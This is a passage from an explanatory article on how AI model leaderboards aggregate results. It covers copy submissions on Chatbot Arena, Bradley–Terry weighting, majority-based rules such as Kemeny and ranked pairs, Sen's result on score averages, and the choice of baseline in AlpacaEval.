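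Each copy in this test had the same results as the original, so adding ten copies of a model C amounts to counting every vote involving C eleven times. With more and more copies, the order of the other models would approach their order by success against C alone.

Repeating the votes also repeats the luck in them. A winning percentage based on 67 votes has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the target may have done well against C by chance. Every copy repeats that result, and searching through all the candidates for C tends to select such cases. Real copies would collect new votes, and the target's luck would not carry over, so the gain of 15 places probably overstates what ten real copies could achieve.

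Arena's current policy admits only "first-party foundation models", so a developer can't enter ten copies of a rival's model. It can enter several models of its own, so the shifts of one to four places from whole families are the more realistic guide. Fleisig and colleagues note that the live text leaderboard has more than five million votes, and they expect that moving a model there would take more copies or votes in absolute terms.

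### Giving less weight to low-ranked models

To limit such effects, Fleisig and colleagues borrow an idea from a variant of the Borda count in which a candidate gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. In the ordinary Borda count, points fall by one per place. Nauru elects its parliament with the variant, while Kiribati has used the ordinary count. Studies cited by Fleisig and colleagues found that nominating extra candidates was effective in Kiribati and much less so in Nauru.

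Votes on pairs don't reveal a full ranking for each voter, so the method needs adapting. Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head results. They then give the wins of the model in place r a weight of

(1 − β) + β/r

and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the weighted wins. With β = 0 this is the ordinary method, and with β = 1 the weight is simply 1/r. The table shows the gains available from adding copies, along with how closely each ranking agrees with the ordinary one before any copies join.

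| β | Largest gain (places) | Average of each model's best gain (places) | Kendall's τ with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the weighting limits extreme gains without reducing typical ones. They chose this value using the same data they used to measure the gains, so it may work less well on other data.

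The weighting also changes the ranking even when no model has been added. A τ of 0.946 means about 40 of the 1,485 pairs are in a different order. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts in full, while a win by the 20th counts for about 0.29 of a win. If these two models split their votes evenly, the weighted result would be about 3.5 to 1 for the top one. The method therefore favours models that are already ahead. The weights come from a ranking of the whole pool, so they can also change when a model joins.

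### Copies as lottery tickets

Even if votes fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, submitting copies can still pay off. Hays and colleagues assume that they do, and study developers who care about how high their best model ranks. They distinguish two effects of adding a copy:

- The copy collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.
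- All the existing models face a new opponent, which can raise or lower their fitted scores. This is the new-competitor effect.

The first effect always helps the developer, but the second can help or hurt. Hays and colleagues prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. They show that, under these conditions, an extra copy benefits a developer whose model has a realistic but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the developer cares about.

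In the simplest example, n developers each submit one model, and all the models are equally good, so each developer has a 1/n chance of first place. If one developer submits k copies of its model, its chance becomes k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers and ten copies, that chance rises from 10% to 53%.

Singh and colleagues observed this kind of luck on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. On the chess scale, a 17-point lead corresponds to winning 52.4% of votes, and the scores' margins of error overlapped. Even so, a developer who could publish only the better result would have gained four places.

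Small errors matter because the models are so close. Hays and colleagues report that the top model on Arena beat the 20th in 58% of votes. That is eight percentage points above an even split, or about 0.4 points per place over 19 places. A winning percentage based on 5,000 votes has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the average gap between neighboring models. The better of two independent scores for the same model is on average 0.56 standard errors above the true value, and the best of six is 1.27 above, so each further copy of the model raises the expected best score by less than the one before.

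To estimate the gains, Hays and colleagues took Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes. They then added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank among the copies. With a single copy, some models gained seven or more places. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes, and among the very best and worst models. As in the study by Fleisig and colleagues, models close to many others benefited most.

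Fleisig and colleagues reuse real votes, so their results include any departure from the Bradley–Terry model, as well as chance variation carried over into the copies. Hays and colleagues rule out such departures, and nearly all the gains they find come from new chance variation. More votes would reduce the gains from chance, but not a gain that arises because a model does unusually well against one particular opponent.

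### Ranges instead of single ranks

Arena publishes a measure of this uncertainty. Since November 2025, its leaderboards have given each model a rank and a rank spread, the range of places it could plausibly hold. LMArena calculates the spread from the confidence intervals around the scores:

- The best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own.
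- The worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own.

In LMArena's example, model C is third by score. Only A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best rank is 2. The intervals of A, B, D and E all extend above the bottom of C's interval, so C's worst rank is 5. LMArena previously reported only the best rank, which favoured new models with few votes and wide intervals.

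The spread helps readers avoid taking a lucky lead too seriously, and many of the one-to-four-place shifts may fall within it. But the intervals describe only the uncertainty from a limited number of votes within the current pool. In the example with A, B and Z, 100,000 votes per pair would make the intervals very narrow, but A would be clearly ahead of B with Z in the pool and clearly behind without it.

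### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to remove the advantage a developer gets from the extra chances at a high score that come with submitting more models. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models with the models. The organisers fit the Bradley–Terry model as usual, then set each model's final score to the lowest of its own fitted score and the fitted scores of all the models its developer ranked above it.

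If the developer had listed the lower-scoring copy of Aya Vision 8B first, the other copy's score would have dropped from 1,069 to 1,052. If it had listed the higher-scoring copy first, neither score would have changed. The developer's best score is therefore always the score of the copy it lists first. Since it can't know in advance which copy will be luckier, submitting two copies gives it no better chance of a high score than submitting one, apart from the small new-competitor effect. The organisers don't need to detect which models are copies.

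The formal guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, no developer can gain more than a chosen margin, however small, over submitting each distinct model exactly once, whatever rankings the developers submit. If their rankings are correct, the adjustment also never increases the largest error among the scores. In the simulations, the average gain from copies fell to about zero, although a few models still gained around two places.

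Incorrect rankings are a greater risk. A developer that ranks a weak model above a strong one pulls the strong one down, and no number of votes will correct this. Some developers may do this deliberately. Suppose a developer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and only the open one could lead its category. Ranking the open model first keeps it from being pulled down if the closed one gets an unluckily low score. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the developer's ranking only where the confidence intervals overlap, so that clear evidence from the votes takes precedence.

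The guarantee from Hays and colleagues also assumes that developers submit all models at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could submit copies one at a time and place each new one at the top of its list until one got a high score. Their paper leaves this problem open, and it matters on a site that adds models every few days.

You-Rank-We-Rank also fails to prevent reversals that don't depend on luck. If A's developer also owns Z, it can truthfully list A above Z. Z's fitted score is already lower than A's, so the adjustment changes neither score, and A still overtakes B.

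## Ranking rules based on majority comparisons

In the example with 100 votes per pair, B won 55 votes against A but fell behind A when Z joined. Pairwise majority would have kept B ahead, because it compares A and B only on their results against each other. Adding, removing or retraining a third model can't change the outcome for that pair, so pairwise majority satisfies IIA for both fixed and changing pools. By Arrow's theorem, however, there are some tables for which its results don't fit into one ranking. Without ties, this happens only when the results contain a cycle.

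### A cycle on Formal Logic

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM's version of MMLU. As in their test of reversals, the voters are different measurements of the same subject, here Formal Logic. The models are GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, an open model from Alibaba.

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
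| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Whichever model a leaderboard ranks first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

The cycle depends on giving each metric one vote, however small the difference between the models. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although it is 25 percentage points less accurate.

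Gordienko and colleagues then searched all 57 subjects for cycles, using every set of three metrics from a list of six: accuracy, response time, two measures of length, and two measures based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers. They found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. But with 22 models, each subject has up to 30,800 combinations of three models and three metrics, so this result doesn't show that a typical combination contains a cycle.

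### Conditions that rule out cycles

If there are no ties, any majority cycle includes three models that form a cycle themselves. Ruling out cycles among every three models therefore rules out all cycles. Gordienko and colleagues study three conditions that do this.

Rankings are single-peaked if there is a way to arrange the models along a line so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower as they get further from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed favouring one end and accuracy the other. The MMLU subject Human Aging provides an example with two versions of GPT-4:

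| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Output length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but all three rankings are consistent with a line that has GPT-4-1106 at one end, GPT-4-0613 in the middle and GPT-3.5 at the other end. The majority order, from best to worst, is GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-1106.

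Single-peaked rankings can't produce a cycle because, of any three models, the one in the middle of the line never comes last. In a cycle, a majority of metrics would have to rank one of the other two models, X, above the middle one. Each of those metrics must rank the remaining model last, so the same majority ranks X above the remaining model. But a cycle would require X to lose to the remaining model. On Formal Logic, each of the three models comes last on one metric, so no such line exists.

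Rankings are group-separable if every set of two or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better. Suppose X and Y are large models and Z is a small one, with the order X, Y, Z on accuracy, Z, Y, X on time and Z, X, Y on length. Each metric ranks Z either above both X and Y or below both, so Z beats X on the same number of metrics as it beats Y. A majority cycle would require Z to beat one of them and lose to the other, so there is no cycle, and the majority order is Z, X, Y. These rankings are not single-peaked, because each model comes last on one metric.

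The third condition is near-agreement, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models. For example, two versions of an accuracy score might give the order A, B, C, D and a third might give A, C, B, D. All three agree on every pair except B and C, and either majority result for that pair gives a consistent ranking.

Single-peaked and group-separable rankings guarantee a consistent result only if the number of metrics is odd, because an even number allows ties, which can also make majority results inconsistent. Rankings that violate all of these conditions may still produce no cycles.

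Adding a near-copy of a model can't create a cycle in a pool that had none. The near-copy has the same results as the original against every other model, so any cycle that included it would imply a cycle among the models already in the pool. Without cycles, the majority ranking places the near-copy directly below the original.

### How often the majority results are consistent

Gordienko and colleagues tested how often majority comparisons fit into one ranking, using 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. Four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy that differed in how strictly an answer had to match the correct one. The other two were response time and output length. Combining each set of models with each set of metrics and each of the 57 subjects gives 198,702 collections of rankings, which they call profiles.

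Majority gave a complete and transitive ranking in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The results for sets of three metrics depended heavily on which metrics they contained:

| Metrics in the set | Consistent majority ranking | Single-peaked | Group-separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only versions of accuracy | 100.00% | 99.98% | 99.77% |
| Two versions of accuracy, plus time or length | 99.94% | 82.39% | 88.33% |
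| One version of accuracy, plus both time and length | 80.84% | 39.79% | 53.61% |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the versions of accuracy rank models almost identically. When two of the three metrics give the same ranking, the majority ranking matches it, and the third metric, speed or length, has no influence. A consistent ranking of this kind is therefore not a compromise between accuracy and the other metric.

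In the last row, majority comparisons give a consistent result no more often than they would with random rankings. Three random rankings produce a consistent majority result 94.4% of the time for three models, 83.0% for four and 67.6% for five. These sizes account for 78 of the 83 model sets, and the average rate for random rankings over all the sets is about 82%. Majority's advantage over random rankings in the overall figures therefore comes mainly from including several versions of accuracy.

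Cycles also become more likely as the pool grows. For the one set of nine models, majority was consistent in 80% of profiles with three metrics. Exactly 80% of the metric sets include at least two versions of accuracy, so few, if any, of the profiles from the other metric sets can have been consistent.

Gordienko and colleagues ran the same kind of test on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for comparing classifiers. The table shows how often majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking and how often one model beat every other, which can happen even when some of the other models form a cycle.

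| Data | Voters | Consistent ranking | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, response time, output length | 3,825 of 4,731 profiles | 3,965 of 4,731 profiles |
| PMLB (6 classifiers) | Accuracy and two measures of robustness | 51 of 63 datasets | 60 of 63 datasets |
| OpenML (7 classifiers) | Accuracy, training time, test time | 40 of 80 datasets | 61 of 80 datasets |

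On OpenML, only four datasets met any of the three conditions, so 36 of the 40 consistent rankings occurred where none of the conditions held. Checking the majority results directly is therefore more useful than checking the conditions.

When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the model that beats all others, if there is one. Otherwise, organisers can report a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. This group had fewer than seven classifiers in 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without an overall winner.

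A majority ranking can still change when the scores are measured again. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length for the 3,825 consistent profiles. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

### Metrics as voters and tasks as voters

These percentages don't transfer to a leaderboard where the voters are tasks. Accuracy and speed often conflict, while a model that is accurate on one task tends to be accurate on others. There can also be more voters, such as HELM's 16 core tasks instead of three metrics.

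The method also produces a separate ranking for each MMLU subject. To combine the 57 rankings, Gordienko and colleagues choose the one that best represents them all, much as a median represents a set of numbers. The three conditions guarantee independence from other models only within each subject, so an added model could still affect the order in the combined ranking.

In their other paper, on rigging benchmarks, Gordienko and colleagues treat tasks as the voters. They find that majority rule is easier than mean win rate to game by training on the tasks. They also compare the accuracy of 22 models on the 57 MMLU subjects, and of 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In both cases, one model beats every other in majority comparisons, so there is no cycle at the top, though there may be cycles lower down.

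*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models on a 253-item financial language dataset. One model clearly led and the other three were close together. According to the paper, cycles are unlikely in such a small set and more likely in larger, more varied ones.

Suppose a model W beats every other model in the pool on a majority of tasks. Adding a dominated model Z, one that is worse than some existing model X on every task, cannot change that. If X is W, then W beats Z on every task. Otherwise, W beats X on most tasks, and it also beats Z on each of those.

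Under any rule that always ranks such a model first, adding dominated models therefore cannot displace it. Such a rule would have kept the same model in first place on the MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard tables. Mean win rate doesn't guarantee this. In the example from Perlitz and colleagues, B beat A on two of three tasks, but adding two dominated models put A first.

### Kemeny's rule

Organisers who need a complete list have to choose how to handle cycles. A rule named after the mathematician John Kemeny picks the ranking that disagrees least with the tasks. It measures disagreement by counting the pairs of models that each task orders the other way and adding up the counts over all tasks. If the majority results are already consistent, Kemeny's rule returns them unchanged.

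The 13-task example, in which adding the near-copy A′ reversed the whole ranking by mean win rate, contains a cycle. A beats B by eight tasks to five, B beats C by nine to four, and C beats A by nine to four. The table shows the total disagreements for the three best orders. The last column gives the totals when A′ is included directly below A in each order.

| Order of the original models | Disagreements without A′ | Disagreements with A′ |
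|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 16 | 28 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 27 |
| A, B, C | 18 | 32 |

Kemeny's rule ranks the models B, C, A without A′ and C, A, A′, B with it. Adding A′, a dominated model, moves B from first place to last.

Every possible ranking must reverse at least one of the majority results in the cycle. Without A′, reversing A's win over B adds the fewest disagreements. Putting B above A creates eight disagreements instead of five, an extra three, while reversing either of the nine-to-four results would add five. But A′ also beats B by eight to five, so once it joins, keeping B first reverses two results and adds six disagreements. Reversing B's win over C still adds only five, so the rule now ranks C above B.

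Kemeny's rule does protect against some additions. It satisfies a weaker version of IIA, used by the economist Peyton Young, called local independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that removing the model at the top or bottom of the ranking leave the order of the others unchanged.

Kemeny's rule meets this requirement, apart from ties. Suppose removing the last-placed model allowed a better order of the rest. Putting that model back at the bottom would add the same disagreements whatever the order of the models above it, so the new full ranking would have a lower total than the original. This is impossible because the original had the lowest total. The same argument works for the top model.

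The protection also applies in reverse, so a newcomer that finishes last can't have changed the order of the others. This covers any newcomer that loses to every other model on a majority of tasks, because Kemeny's rule always puts such a model last. It doesn't cover A′, which is worse than A on every task but beats B on eight and finishes third, between A and B.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend Kemeny's rule as the ideal way to combine the tasks of a language benchmark. They cite Young and Arthur Levenglick's 1978 proof that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats all models alike, puts a model first if it beats every other by a majority, and keeps any ranking on which separate groups of tasks agree.

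In practice, Colombo and colleagues compute a Borda count instead, because finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no method is known to be fast on every large table. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four models to about 2.7 × 10^32 for 30. The Borda count is quick to calculate, and the total disagreement of its ranking is at most five times the minimum. In the 13-task example with A′, it ranks the models A, C, B, A′, which gives 35 disagreements when the minimum is 27.

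Apart from ties, a leaderboard that follows this procedure has the same reversals as one that uses mean win rate. Unlike Kemeny's rule, it also doesn't guarantee first place to a model that beats all the others.

### Ranked pairs and independence of clones

Another rule, ranked pairs, deals with cycles by discarding the weakest results. Nicolaus Tideman proposed it in 1987. It goes through the majority wins from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted wins determine the ranking.

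In the 13-task example without A′, the rule first accepts B's win over C and C's win over A, both by nine tasks to four. It then skips A's eight-to-five win over B because including it would complete a cycle, so the final order is B, C, A.

With A′ included, the largest win is A's over A′, by 13 to zero. Next come B's win over C and C's wins over A and A′, all by nine to four. A and A′ each beat B by eight to five, but the rule skips these two wins because they contradict wins already accepted. The resulting order is B, C, A, A′, so adding the near-copy doesn't change the order of the other three. Ranked pairs considers wins one at a time, so two wins of eight to five don't outweigh one of nine to four, whereas in Kemeny's total they do.

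This is an instance of a general property called independence of clones. A and A′ are clones because no other model ranks between them on any task. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of a group of clones doesn't affect the chances of winning for any candidate outside the group. Ranked pairs has this property if ties between equally large wins are broken in a suitable way, but mean win rate and Kemeny's rule do not.

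The property also covers copies that sometimes beat the original. The layered rule described earlier lost its protection when A′ outscored A on one task, but ranked pairs is unaffected as long as A and A′ are adjacent in every task's ranking.

But a model is not a clone of another if a third model ranks between them on even one task, so real sibling models are rarely clones. In the following invented example, P′ is worse than P on all 13 tasks and ranks directly below it on 11 of them. On the other two, Q and R rank between them.

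| Number of tasks | Order without P′ | Order with P′ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, P′, Q, R |
| 2 | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, P′ |
| 2 | Q, R, P | Q, R, P, P′ |
| 5 | R, P, Q | R, P, P′, Q |

Without P′, P beats Q by 11 to 2, Q beats R by 8 to 5, and R beats P by 7 to 6. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, which gives the order P, Q, R.

When P′ is added, it beats Q by nine to four but loses to R by nine to four. Both margins are larger than Q's margin over R, so the rule accepts these results first. They place R above P′ and P′ above Q, so the rule skips Q's win over R. R's narrow win over P then no longer conflicts with the accepted results, and the rule accepts it too. The order becomes R, P, P′, Q. Adding a dominated model has moved R from last place to first, although the scores of P, Q and R haven't changed.

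If P′ had ranked directly below P on all 13 tasks, the original three models would have stayed in the order P, Q, R. The two tasks where it did not were enough to allow the reversal. The reversal also required a cycle among the original models. If P had beaten both Q and R by a majority, adding a dominated model could not have moved P out of first place.

Ranked pairs has another drawback, which follows from Young and Levenglick's theorem. It treats all models alike and ranks a model first if it beats every other model. But because it differs from Kemeny's rule, it must sometimes fail the theorem's remaining property, so the two halves of a benchmark can give the same ranking while the full benchmark gives a different one.

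### Majority rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE

Rofin and colleagues include several majority-based rules in Vote'n'Rank, a set of eight voting rules for benchmarks. They leave out Kemeny's rule because it is hard to compute. Two of the rules they include, Copeland and minimax, always give a ranking but allow ties:

- Copeland's rule ranks each model by the number of models it beats by a majority minus the number that beat it.
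- The minimax rule looks at each model's worst majority defeat, and ranks the model higher if it lost on fewer tasks in that defeat.

In the original 13-task example, all three models have one win and one loss, so they tie under Copeland's rule. After A′ joins, A and C have two wins and one loss each, while B and A′ each have one win and two losses. Adding the near-copy therefore moves B from a tie for first to a tie for last. Under minimax, B stays first because its worst defeat is on eight tasks, while the worst defeats of A and C are on nine.

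Rofin and colleagues tested these rules on the leaderboards of two older language benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems), treating each task as a voter. They started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often a new system changed the existing ranking. The table shows the average number of changes over 50 runs and the number of ties on the full leaderboard.

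| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE | Ties on GLUE | Ties on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 7.96 | 5.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.76 | 0.90 | 6 | 2 |
| Minimax | 2.94 | 1.14 | 21 | 17 |

Each run had 28 additions on GLUE and 20 on SuperGLUE. Under the Borda count, more than a quarter of these additions changed the ranking. Copeland's rule cut the number of changes by about two thirds on GLUE and five sixths on SuperGLUE. Minimax did almost as well, but it produced so many ties that it may have had fewer strict orderings to overturn.

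This is more relevant to ordinary leaderboards than the tests with accuracy and speed, because the voters are tasks and the systems are real submissions. But it covers only two benchmarks, and the newcomers include strong systems as well as weak ones. Rofin and colleagues did not test ranked pairs, so their results don't show how often that method's protection against clones would have made a difference.

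## Score averages, fixed opponents and the rules leaderboards use

Majority-based rules only make reversals rarer, while a plain average of the scores rules them out. Each model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding or removing other models can't change the order of the rest. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, describes the average as the prevailing rule in benchmarking.

The drawback is that an average treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. In the earlier three-task example, A scores 10 on every task and B scores 12, 12 and 8, so B leads by 32 points to 30. If the organisers awarded three marks instead of one for each correct answer on Task 3, A would lead by 50 to 48.

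| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original marks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| B, original marks | 12 | 12 | 8 | 10.7 |
| A, Task 3 tripled | 10 | 10 | 30 | 16.7 |
| B, Task 3 tripled | 12 | 12 | 24 | 16.0 |

A moves ahead of B. In general, if the organisers multiply the scores on each task j by a number c(j), A is ahead of B when

[sum of c(j) × (A's score − B's score) over every task j] > 0

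Choosing a unit for a task therefore sets its weight. In the example, A leads whenever the multiplier on Task 3 is greater than two.

Tasks can have unequal influence on an average even when every score is a percentage. Zhang and Hardt point out that improvements may be easier on one task than on another, so an average rewards progress on the easier task more. A task also affects the ranking more when the models' scores on it are far apart than when they are close together.

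### Sen's result on numerical scores

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to an average, because an average uses the scores themselves and not just the rankings. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility also holds for numerical scores unless they are comparable across tasks.

If the unit and zero point of each task's scores are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit, the ranking should stay the same when the organisers multiply all the scores on one task by a positive number or add a constant to them. With at least three models, no rule can meet this requirement together with Arrow's other conditions. One of those conditions is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which here means that the order of models A and B depends only on their scores.

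The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's theorem by showing that the order of A and B depends only on which of them wins each task. If each task orders A and B the same way in two tables, multiplying by a positive number and adding or subtracting a constant can turn their scores on that task in the first table into their scores in the second. For example, if A and B score 10 and 12 on Task 1 in the first table and 50 and 90 in the second, multiplying the first pair by 20 and subtracting 150 gives the second pair. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking, and the other models' scores don't affect the order of A and B, so the rule must order A and B the same way in both tables.

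This result doesn't apply to an average, because multiplying the scores on one task can change the ranking. Averaging only requires a point to be worth the same on every task. The zero points don't have to match, since adding five points to every model's score on a task raises all the averages equally.

If zero has a fixed meaning on every task, organisers can compare ratios instead of points. The geometric mean does this by multiplying a model's scores together and taking a root. In the example, the product is 1,152 for B and 1,000 for A. Tripling the scores on Task 3 triples both products, so B stays ahead. Adding another model changes neither product, so it can't reorder A and B.

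However, this rule assumes that doubling a score is worth the same on every task, whether from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. The result can also depend on whether the organisers count successes or errors. Suppose A answers 98% and 50% of the questions correctly on two tasks, and B answers 90% and 60%. B ranks higher on successes because the product of its success rates is larger, 5,400 to 4,900. But A's error rates are 2% and 50%, and B's are 10% and 40%, so A ranks higher on errors, with a product of 100 to B's 400.

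### Changing the weights on seven benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings by average score depend on the weights of the tasks. They used seven benchmarks, each with 6 to 57 tasks and 16 to 107 models: GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU, MTEB, the image-recognition benchmark VTAB, and OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open language models.

Suppose two models score 90% and 80% on a task made up of yes/no questions. If half of the correct answers in the task's answer key are replaced with random ones, the expected scores fall to 70% and 65%. The better model is still ahead, but the gap has halved. Adding this kind of noise to a task is therefore equivalent to reducing its weight in the average.

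For each benchmark, a program searched for the mix of noise levels that would change the ranking the most. It had to leave at least 1% of each task's answers intact, but this minimum was lower if the spread of scores on one task was more than 100 times the spread on another. The table gives results for three of the benchmarks, with diversity and rank change measured as in the test with added models.

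| Benchmark | Diversity of the tasks | Share of reversed pairs | Maximum rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

On OpenLLM, with 100 models, a maximum rank change of 0.86 means one model moved about 85 places. Diversity correlates with the share of reversed pairs at 0.96 and with the maximum rank change at 0.77. This is expected because no choice of positive weights can reverse two models if one scores higher than the other on every task.

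The search allows one task to count a hundred times as much as another, which few organisers would do by accident. With at least 10% of the answers intact, the maximum rank change was still between 0.18 and 0.71. With at least half of the answers intact, no task could count more than twice as much as another, but on OpenLLM 13% of the pairs still reversed and one model moved about 45 places.

These results can't show whether averages or win rates are more stable. Zhang and Hardt tested averages by reweighting tasks and win rates by adding models. Changing a task's scale doesn't affect a win rate, and adding a model doesn't affect an average, so they tested each rule only with the kind of change that can affect it.

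### Rescaling scores by the pool's minimum and maximum

A common way to put tasks on the same scale is to give the worst model in the pool a 0 on each task, the best a 1, and the others a value in between:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score in the pool) / (highest score in the pool − lowest score in the pool)

The original unit and zero point no longer matter. By Sen's result, this method must then violate one of the other conditions, and it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

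In a pool of only A and B, the rescaled scores are 0, 0 and 1 for A and 1, 1 and 0 for B, so B leads by an average of 0.67 to 0.33. A third model, Z, then joins the pool with raw scores of 0, 0 and 7, which are worse than both A's and B's on every task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

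A now leads B. Z's very low scores stretch the range on Tasks 1 and 2 from 2 points to 12, so B's two-point leads there shrink from 1 to 0.17. On Task 3, the range grows only from 2 to 3, so A's lead shrinks only from 1 to 0.67.

This is worse than the reversals under mean win rate in two respects. First, Z reverses the order of A and B here despite finishing last on every task, whereas under mean win rate a model that loses to both on every task can't change their order. Second, a single very low score can stretch a task's range however large the pool is, while a single newcomer to a large pool can overturn only a small gap in mean win rate.

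A good model can also get such scores. Liang and colleagues mention that in *HELM Lite*, models sometimes lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. Under pool-based rescaling, one model that failed a task because of formatting could greatly reduce that task's weight for all the other models. A developer could also exploit the rule by submitting a second model built to fail the tasks on which its main model is behind.

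Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation across the pool has the same weakness. Before Z joins, the gap between A and B is two standard deviations on every task. Afterwards the gap is 0.38 on Tasks 1 and 2 and 1.60 on Task 3, so A again moves ahead.

Organisers can avoid the problem by choosing two reference points for each task, such as the score from random guessing and a perfect score, and keeping them when new models join. The lowest and highest scores in the first version of the leaderboard would also work, as long as the organisers never update them.

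The anchors still determine the weights. If they are 0 and 20 on all three tasks, B leads A by 0.53 to 0.50. If the anchors on Task 3 are 5 and 10 instead, A's two-point lead there becomes 0.4 after rescaling, more than B's combined lead of 0.2 on the other two tasks, so A is ahead. But the organisers choose the anchors once, and later submissions can't change them.

### Win rate against a fixed opponent

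Organisers can also keep using win rates but compare every model with the same opponent. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, works this way. A language model judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. The leaderboard ranks models by their win rates against this baseline, so adding another model can't change the order of the existing ones.

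The choice of baseline can change it, however. The table shows how A and B from the three-task example do against three possible opponents.

| Opponent's scores | Tasks won by A | Tasks won by B |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 11, 11, 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 3 |

A fixed opponent acts as a pass mark on each task. If it is too weak, every good model passes every task and the leaderboard can't separate them. A fixed opponent therefore becomes less useful as models improve.

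Fixing the opponent also doesn't remove a weak model's influence on the ranking. Ranking models by their win rate against a fixed model Z gives the order that mean win rate approaches as more copies of Z are added to the pool. The advantage is that the organisers choose Z, and developers can't change it by submitting more models.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how much AlpacaEval's ranking depends on its baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair among 20 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position, they ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, calling the judge twice for each order.

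They then ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only four of the 20 models had the same place in every ranking. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same place.

These figures may make the rankings look more disordered than they were, because a swap between two neighbouring models moves both models but reverses only one pair. If 39% of the models differ in place, about eight have moved, which could take as few as four such swaps, reversing four of the 190 pairs.

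The ranking depends on the baseline because the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale of strength. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons with each other, so they tie if GPT-4o is the baseline. But GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o won 68%, so GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher if Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

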